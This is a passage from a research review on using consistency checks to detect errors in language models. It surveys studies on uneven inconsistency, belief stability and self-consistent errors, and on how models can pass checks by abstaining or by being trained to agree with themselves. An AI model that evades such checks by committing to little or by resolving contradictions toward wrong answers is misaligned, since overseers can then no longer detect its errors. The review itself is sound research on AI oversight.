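| Easy domain | 4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Hard domain | 20% | 10% | 8.7% |
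| Average | 12% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Hard domain's share of contradictions | 83% | 96% | 83% |

The successors have the same average, so they look identical in a study that reports only the average. But someone who uses the unevenly improved model only for hard questions will meet contradictions at almost twice the average rate.

The average rate also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions were easy, uneven improvement would cut the average by three quarters, from 5.6% to 1.4%, even though the rate in the hard domain had only halved.

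### Uneven gains within one model family

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the gap in consistency between a small and a large model varied by benchmark. With reasoning on, the average mismatch rate across rewordings on the four benchmarks was 51% lower for the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters than for the one with 0.6 billion. The rate was 82% lower for competition maths, 75% for school maths, 53% for common misconceptions and only 28% for obscure facts. If each benchmark counts equally, obscure facts made up 39% of the small model's mismatches and 58% of the large model's.

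This fits the uneven hypothesis much better than the uniform one. With reasoning off, the gap was even wider, because mismatches on obscure facts rose with model size while other mismatches fell. However, most of the large model's mismatches on obscure facts involved declining to answer rather than making two conflicting claims.

Other tests also found contradictions concentrated in a few places. In Potash's study of current assistants, the contradictions were tiny when the items stated every probability and large for claims with several parts. In Gu and Chen's logic test, quantifier questions accounted for 40 of the 47 families that GPT-5.4 failed with high reasoning, compared with 4 of 47 without reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that variation between Qwen3's answers fell much more slowly with model size on the hardest exam questions than on easy ones.

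In a very hard domain, inconsistency may rise before it falls as models improve. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *a* each time, the chance that exactly one of two independent answers is correct is 2*a*(1 − *a*). This is about 10% when *a* is 0.05, 50% when *a* is 0.5, and about 10% again when *a* is 0.95. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore look as consistent as one that is nearly always right, and a model that is starting to learn the subject will look less consistent than either.

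*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows how common consistent failure can be. In the study, agents based on four models answered 200 questions repeatedly. The study classed 36 questions as hard because the agents' average accuracy on them was below 40%. Agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and hard question, and were consistently wrong in 52 of them. Part of this result follows from the definition of "hard", since the agents mostly failed those questions. The strictness of the marking also mattered, because under a more lenient standard, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy on hard questions for all four models.

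### Questions that people find easy

If models failed only where people struggle, users could trust them on simple tasks and check the rest. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether models fail this way by comparing their errors with human judgments of difficulty in areas such as arithmetic, geography and science. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the 189 participants lived in the US and the UK.

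Models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made some errors however easy the questions were, and people could not reliably spot them. Their answers became more stable when questions were reworded, though rewording still changed some answers to both easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples are anecdotal, and all of these models are now old.

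A much newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 544 easy questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each question (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

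The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed only about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families, and it is highly reliable on most of the others.

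All five models solved every family at least once, so most of their failures were lapses in an ability they had. But the family score doesn't measure only contradiction, because a model also fails a family if it misreads one variant the same way every time, even though its repeated answers agree.

The result is weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues' selection removed most of the questions that models answer reliably. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that all five models get right 99% of the time has an 18% chance of being kept after those 20 attempts, while one that they get right 80% of the time has a 99% chance.

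The questions are also "easy for people" only in a limited sense. At least three of four human raters solved each original question, but Faisal reports that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' single-try accuracy. The raters made one attempt each, so we don't know how many families a person would pass.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). But models were also about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it included an image. Mistakes about position, direction or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%.

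Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. The uneven hypothesis predicts this if we substitute reasoning effort for capability. A model that has misjudged an object's position can reason at length from that mistake.

### Beliefs about cities, medicines and words

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to conflicts among beliefs than errors in reading an image are. They give the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Norway may be strong on its own but fragile in combination with its other beliefs.

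For a statement *P* that the model believes, they define

stability(*P*) = the share of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

Here *x* is any statement the model doesn't reject, and *t* is the lowest probability of truth among the statements it believes. If 880 of 1,000 statements *x* leave the probability of *P* above *t*, the stability of *P* is 0.88. Most statements in the city test are about other cities and give no reason to doubt *P*, so a coherent model should score close to 1.

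The researchers read the probabilities from internal activity with probes, the kind of classifier Sturgeon and colleagues used in their role-play experiments. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the median across models. Distance from coherence is how many percentage points each probability would typically have to change to make the whole set coherent.

| Subject | Stability | Distance from coherence |
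|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| Definitions of words | 0.74 | 6.2 |

Beliefs about cities were the most stable in 11 of the 12 models. Model size had no consistent relationship with stability. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and medicines than larger models in the same family, but this was largely not the case for beliefs about words. The subject of a belief therefore predicted its stability better than model size did.

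Different models also tended to have the same fragile beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly each model held them. Correlations between pairs of models were typically only 0.23 to 0.31, but 99% were positive. Something about the statements may make them fragile, though the probes could also introduce errors that the models share.

Some of the differences between subjects may come from the mix of statements in each test, since a model's stability depends on which statements it doesn't reject. Each test includes statements about made-up things, on which a model should suspend judgment. These account for about 41% of the statements about words, 24% of those about cities and 14% of those about medicines. Dies and colleagues also found that a second way of estimating the probabilities pushed the scores towards 1, so the exact values mean little outside the method that produced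 them.

Stability had some connection with behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly and challenged each one three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 11 of those 30.

### Four meanings of "hard"

The uneven hypothesis is vague until we specify what makes a domain hard. The domain could be hard for people, hard for the model, rare in the training data, or lacking in feedback, meaning that developers have no reliable way to reward correct answers. These properties often overlap. Obscure facts usually have all four, so slow progress on them doesn't tell us which one matters.

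The available data can separate difficulty for people from other factors, and they suggest it is a poor guide to where inconsistencies remain. Most people find competition maths harder than school maths, yet Qwen3's mismatches fell slightly more on the competition problems. *Humanity's First Exam* found repeated failures on questions that most people can answer at a glance.

Difficulty for the model is a better guide, but it is circular if "hard" simply means that models often get a question wrong. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) partly avoids this by using one model to set the difficulty of questions for others. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, this measure correlated strongly with the results of all but the weakest models. The choice of reference matters, though, since Qwen3-14B could certify the difficulty of 51 of the 107 valid questions and Qwen3-8B only 32. The test also measures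 success rather than consistency.

Rarity is harder to study because most developers don't publish their training data. One approach is to compare languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested people and models on 42 comprehension questions per language, asked each question three times, and counted it as stable if the answers were all correct or all wrong. A question can be easy for native speakers of a language that appears rarely in training data, so this design can separate rarity from difficulty for people, but not from feedback, because developers probably also do less post-training in those languages.

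Experiments with invented facts can directly control how rare a fact is. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, extra examples helped only with the people described in them. This is good evidence that exposure matters, at least for combining facts.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, which may help explain Qwen3's large gains there. But programs can check code too, and in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), coding questions were among those on which ten models' responses drifted most. Responses to questions about specialist knowledge also drifted a lot, while responses to safety and conversational questions drifted least, perhaps because developers train models to handle them in a particular way. The measure probably counts harmless differences as well as contradictions, since even the steadiest of the 62 questions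 had an average deviation of 49%, and two different programs can both be correct.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of rarity from that of missing feedback. To do that, researchers could train a model on invented facts that all appear equally often, reward correct answers about only half of them, and compare how often the model contradicts itself on each half. They could repeat this with models of several sizes to see whether contradictions become less frequent at different rates in the two halves.

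## What consistency checks could still reveal in superhuman systems

As AI systems come to know more than their users, consistency checks will probably find fewer contradictions, either because few errors remain or because the remaining errors are consistent with one another.

### Ten flags, two explanations

Consistency checks flag some answers as suspect. The catch rate is the share of all errors that the checks flag, and the precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Without knowing the right answers, people can see only the number of flags.

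Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 1,000 are wrong. Consistency checks catch half of the errors and raise no false alarms, so they flag 500 answers. The same checks flag only ten answers from a later version of the model, and there are at least two possible explanations for the drop.

| | Original model | Later model, first explanation | Later model, second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
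| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Flags | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors without a flag | 500 | 10 | 90 |

The later model is much more accurate on either explanation. But the drop in flags fits both equally well, and someone who assumes that the checks still catch half of all errors would expect ten undetected errors when there may be ninety.

False alarms make the flags harder to interpret. Answers that break a rule of probability can't all be right, but a check can flag correct answers if its writer misjudged how the questions are related, as with the courts that could "block" a rule without "striking it down". Suppose the checks also flag one in every 1,000 correct answers. For the original model, they would flag 500 real errors and 9 correct answers, so a flag would be right 98% of the time. For the later model, which makes only 20 errors, they would flag 10 real errors and about 10 correct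 answers, so a flag would be right only half the time. Precision drops because errors have become rarer, even though the checks work as well as before.

### Evidence that inconsistency tracks error

Paleka and colleagues tested whether contradictions predict mistakes in forecasters based on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. For each forecaster, they measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it and its average squared error once the outcomes were known. The table gives some of the correlations between the two measures. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

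| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check tests whether the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both A and B. It was far more informative than the negation check. The combined checks predicted accuracy slightly better than the exam did.

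These correlations help rank forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. They don't show how often a check would catch an error, and they partly reflect better models being better at everything. Potash found that within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, which is more useful for deciding which answers to distrust.

Newer models make few errors on some simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models rated bitcoin as no more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000, and whether their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent. Most models did very well on both.

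But contradictions are still common when a system researches related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. For a statement and its negation, the average squared violation was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes where exactly one must happen, the average was 0.224, equivalent to a total that misses 1 by about 0.47.

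Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, looked at individual answers instead of whole forecasters. They tested 26 models, 16 on six benchmarks and the other ten only on a statistics exam. Before each question, they placed a sentence on the same topic that didn't help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they wrote that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They compared 30 answers given with such sentences to 30 given without, reasoning that a model should be unaffected if it knows the answer.

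The table shows how often each method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less stable than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Repeating the question | Adding a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 |
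| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

The added sentence helped on every benchmark, and the method generally worked better in larger Llama and Mistral models. This suggests that instability can become a clearer sign of error as models improve. The method was barely better than guessing on statistics questions, where Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions to which models gave wrong but stable answers.

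A check that scores well in this table can still be of little use if wrong answers are rare. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Two thirds of its flags are correct when 30% of answers are wrong, but fewer than 5% of its flags are correct when only 1% of answers are wrong.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge of related facts makes an answer more robust. They found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Perfect agreement across repeated answers therefore did not show how easily misleading context could change them.

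For each fact, they also asked about an average of nearly eight neighbouring facts, such as other details of a mathematician's career. Their score multiplies the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the neighbours. They then had simulated peers push the Qwen3 model towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern.

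This supports the idea that a belief is more secure when the beliefs around it are sound. But calculating the score requires the right answers to the neighbouring questions, so it isn't a consistency check and can't be used where nobody knows those answers.

### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the mistakes that repeating a question can't expose. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all matched the model's usual wrong answer.

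On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If a small model makes 800 varying errors and 300 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 200 and 300, repeating the questions could expose 73% of the small model's errors but only 40% of the large model's. The large model would still produce fewer flags, and its unflagged answers would be more reliable than the small model's.

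This matches Hägele and colleagues' results on easy exam questions, where variance fell faster than bias. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the trend in the catch rate may depend on difficulty. The trend is also compatible with the better scores that Wu and colleagues found in larger models, because those scores improve when right answers become steadier, even if a growing share of the wrong answers become steady too.

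A detector that looks for variation among repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors, on the same scale as in the table above, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Almost by definition, self-consistent errors give such a detector little variation to find. Checks that compare answers to different questions could still expose some of these errors, but Tan and colleagues did not test such checks.

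A model may also approve its own mistakes when it reviews its work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a certain property and then judged whether the result had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then try to answer it.

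The researchers compared these self-consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1-point higher self-consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This is weak evidence that coherence itself causes errors. The pattern held between models, but a given model wasn't more likely to be wrong about the concepts it applied most consistently. A model that tends to say yes would also pass many of the tests and approve many mistakes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate this tendency from consistency. The association weakened substantially when they removed one test, which measured whether a model would endorse its own answer despite incomplete reasoning. The medical answers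 had a similar fault, since they often omitted warnings or advice on when to seek urgent care. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a model for its self-consistency alone.

### Passing by committing to little

A model can also avoid contradictions by rarely taking a position. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small open models some premises and asked two questions about each conclusion: do the premises imply it, and do they imply its negation? If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the model gives to "yes", then

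commitment = *p*₁ + *p*₂, and violation = max(0, commitment − 1).

The sum can correctly be less than 1, because the premises may not settle the question. But a model whose commitment never exceeds 1 will never break the rule, however little it understands. The researchers counted a conclusion as decided when one probability was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1. The table shows the results for 204 conclusions.

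| Model | Conclusions decided | Conclusions with a violation | Accuracy when decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 6.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79.4% | 100% | 34.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself far less than the other models, but it decided only 15 of the 204 conclusions and abstained about as often when the premises settled the question as when they didn't. The larger Qwen model contradicted itself much less than the smaller one, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower (38.2% vs. 40.2%).

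These models are far from superhuman, but the same arithmetic applies to any system, so a count of contradictions needs to come with the share of questions the system answered. Checks on credences are harder to evade by leaving questions unanswered, because giving 0.1 to both a statement and its negation violates the rule that the two must sum to 1.

### When a check becomes a training target

Training a model to pass a consistency check removes contradictions, which can happen either by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the other answers to match it.

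Suppose a model answers 500 pairs of related questions and gets exactly one answer wrong in each pair. A consistency check flags every pair. Developers then train the model to answer consistently, and training resolves 70% of the conflicts in favour of the right answer. Both answers are now right in 350 pairs and wrong in 150, so the number of wrong answers has fallen from 500 to 300, but the check no longer detects any of them. If training had resolved fewer than half of the conflicts correctly, the model would have become less accurate and still passed every check.

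Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to reconcile the GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers, using 1,587 questions with known outcomes. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Squared error | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Specific event rated above a general one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Use a language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
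| Average ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Train a model on reasoning and outcomes | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The two methods that removed every violation did the least to improve accuracy. The most accurate method trained a Qwen model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the forecasts. The training penalized inaccurate forecasts as well as inconsistent ones. Without that reasoning, the improvement in squared error shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

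This is good evidence that resolving contradictions can correct errors when a model can access the relevant evidence and developers can score it against real outcomes. The experiment did not measure whether the remaining contradictions were still a useful sign of error.

Developers sometimes have no outcomes to score answers against, so they reward agreement alone. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, so a model that answered 0 to every question would earn the maximum reward.

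Training a model on its own majority votes can also reinforce a wrong majority. If 60% of the model's answers are wrong in the same way, training rewards those and discourages the right ones, so the majority grows. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions, where people most need the checks. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on majority votes raised agreement much faster than training it on correct answers, but accuracy did not rise to match.

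Majority-vote training sometimes works. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards based on a model's own outputs could improve Qwen models in maths and science, where their pretraining was strong. A small Llama base model first needed training on written reasoning, and extra maths pretraining increased its gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that wrong votes push the model in one direction when their errors share a common component across a batch of questions, but can largely cancel out when their errors are unrelated.

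Training a model to give stable answers has a similar risk. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 new facts and trained it to give the same answers in many contexts. Its accuracy under misleading pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% with the best alternative method. They warn that the same technique could make a false belief harder to correct.

### Keeping checks informative

As a safeguard, developers can keep some consistency checks out of training. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent with other rules, so a held-out check could reveal that the improvement was narrow. They also propose having a second system look for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. In a superhuman chess engine, a targeted search of this kind found large contradictions that random sampling mostly missed. Held-out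 checks lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a model, because this selects for versions that pass them.

Harder links between questions can also help. A false belief usually has many consequences, and to pass every check, the model must give wrong answers about all of them that fit together. If each of 20 links had an independent 10% chance of exposing an error, together they would expose 88% of errors. In practice, the links often miss the same errors, and a model that has learned a consistent false rule, like those in Krestnikov's experiments, could pass all 20 checks.

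More links also produce more false alarms. If each link wrongly flags 0.1% of correct answers, 20 links will flag about 2% of them. For 10,000 answers with 100 errors, the checks would flag 88 real errors and about 196 correct answers. People would need to examine the flagged answers carefully, which is difficult when the system knows more than they do.

Researchers can estimate a check's catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), models reviewed medical-physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations.

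Those figures could be misleading about real use, because most of the planted errors were large and real errors are rare. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, a check with a 96.7% catch rate and a 4% false-alarm rate would flag mostly correct ones, and only about a fifth of the flagged calculations would be wrong. Some false alarms could also cause harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 16 correct results and supplied an incorrect replacement each time.

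Researchers also need to repeat the test after further training, which can change the share of errors a method catches. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) used planted errors to test two methods of finding discrepancies between translations of farm-machinery manuals. Fine-tuning the underlying model lowered one method's catch rate from 81% to 65% and raised the other's from 19% to 91%.

To apply this to beliefs, developers could train a copy of a model on 100 false statements and see how many the consistency checks expose. If the checks exposed ten, ten flags on the original model would suggest about 100 errors instead of 20. The estimate would be rough, since ten catches out of 100 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 5% to 18%. It would also depend on the planted beliefs resembling natural ones. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that newly trained beliefs are generally more brittle than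 those from pretraining. Planted falsehoods may therefore be easier to expose, which would make the checks look more effective than they are.

Another model can provide a partly independent check. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model's internal activity to an error detector, which improved its scores on self-consistent errors. But Mancoridis and Hitzig cite evidence that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes, so agreement between two of them may be weaker evidence than it seems.

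The most reliable safeguard is to connect the system's answers to facts that people can verify. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that agreement among a model's own answers gives no independent guarantee that they are correct. Outside tools can check some answers immediately, but others can only be checked later. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when researchers will be able to compare the contradictions found with forecasters' errors.

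Greater coherence could make this kind of verification more powerful. Suppose a model predicts that a new battery will last 20 years. Nobody can test that soon, but the prediction may imply how much capacity the battery should lose in its first three months. If the model is coherent, a mistaken belief about the battery's chemistry should affect both predictions, and a laboratory can test the short-term one. An incoherent model might be right about the first three months and wrong about the 20 years, so the laboratory result would be falsely reassuring unless someone also compared the two predictions. Neither check will expose a false belief that has no consequences people can observe in time.
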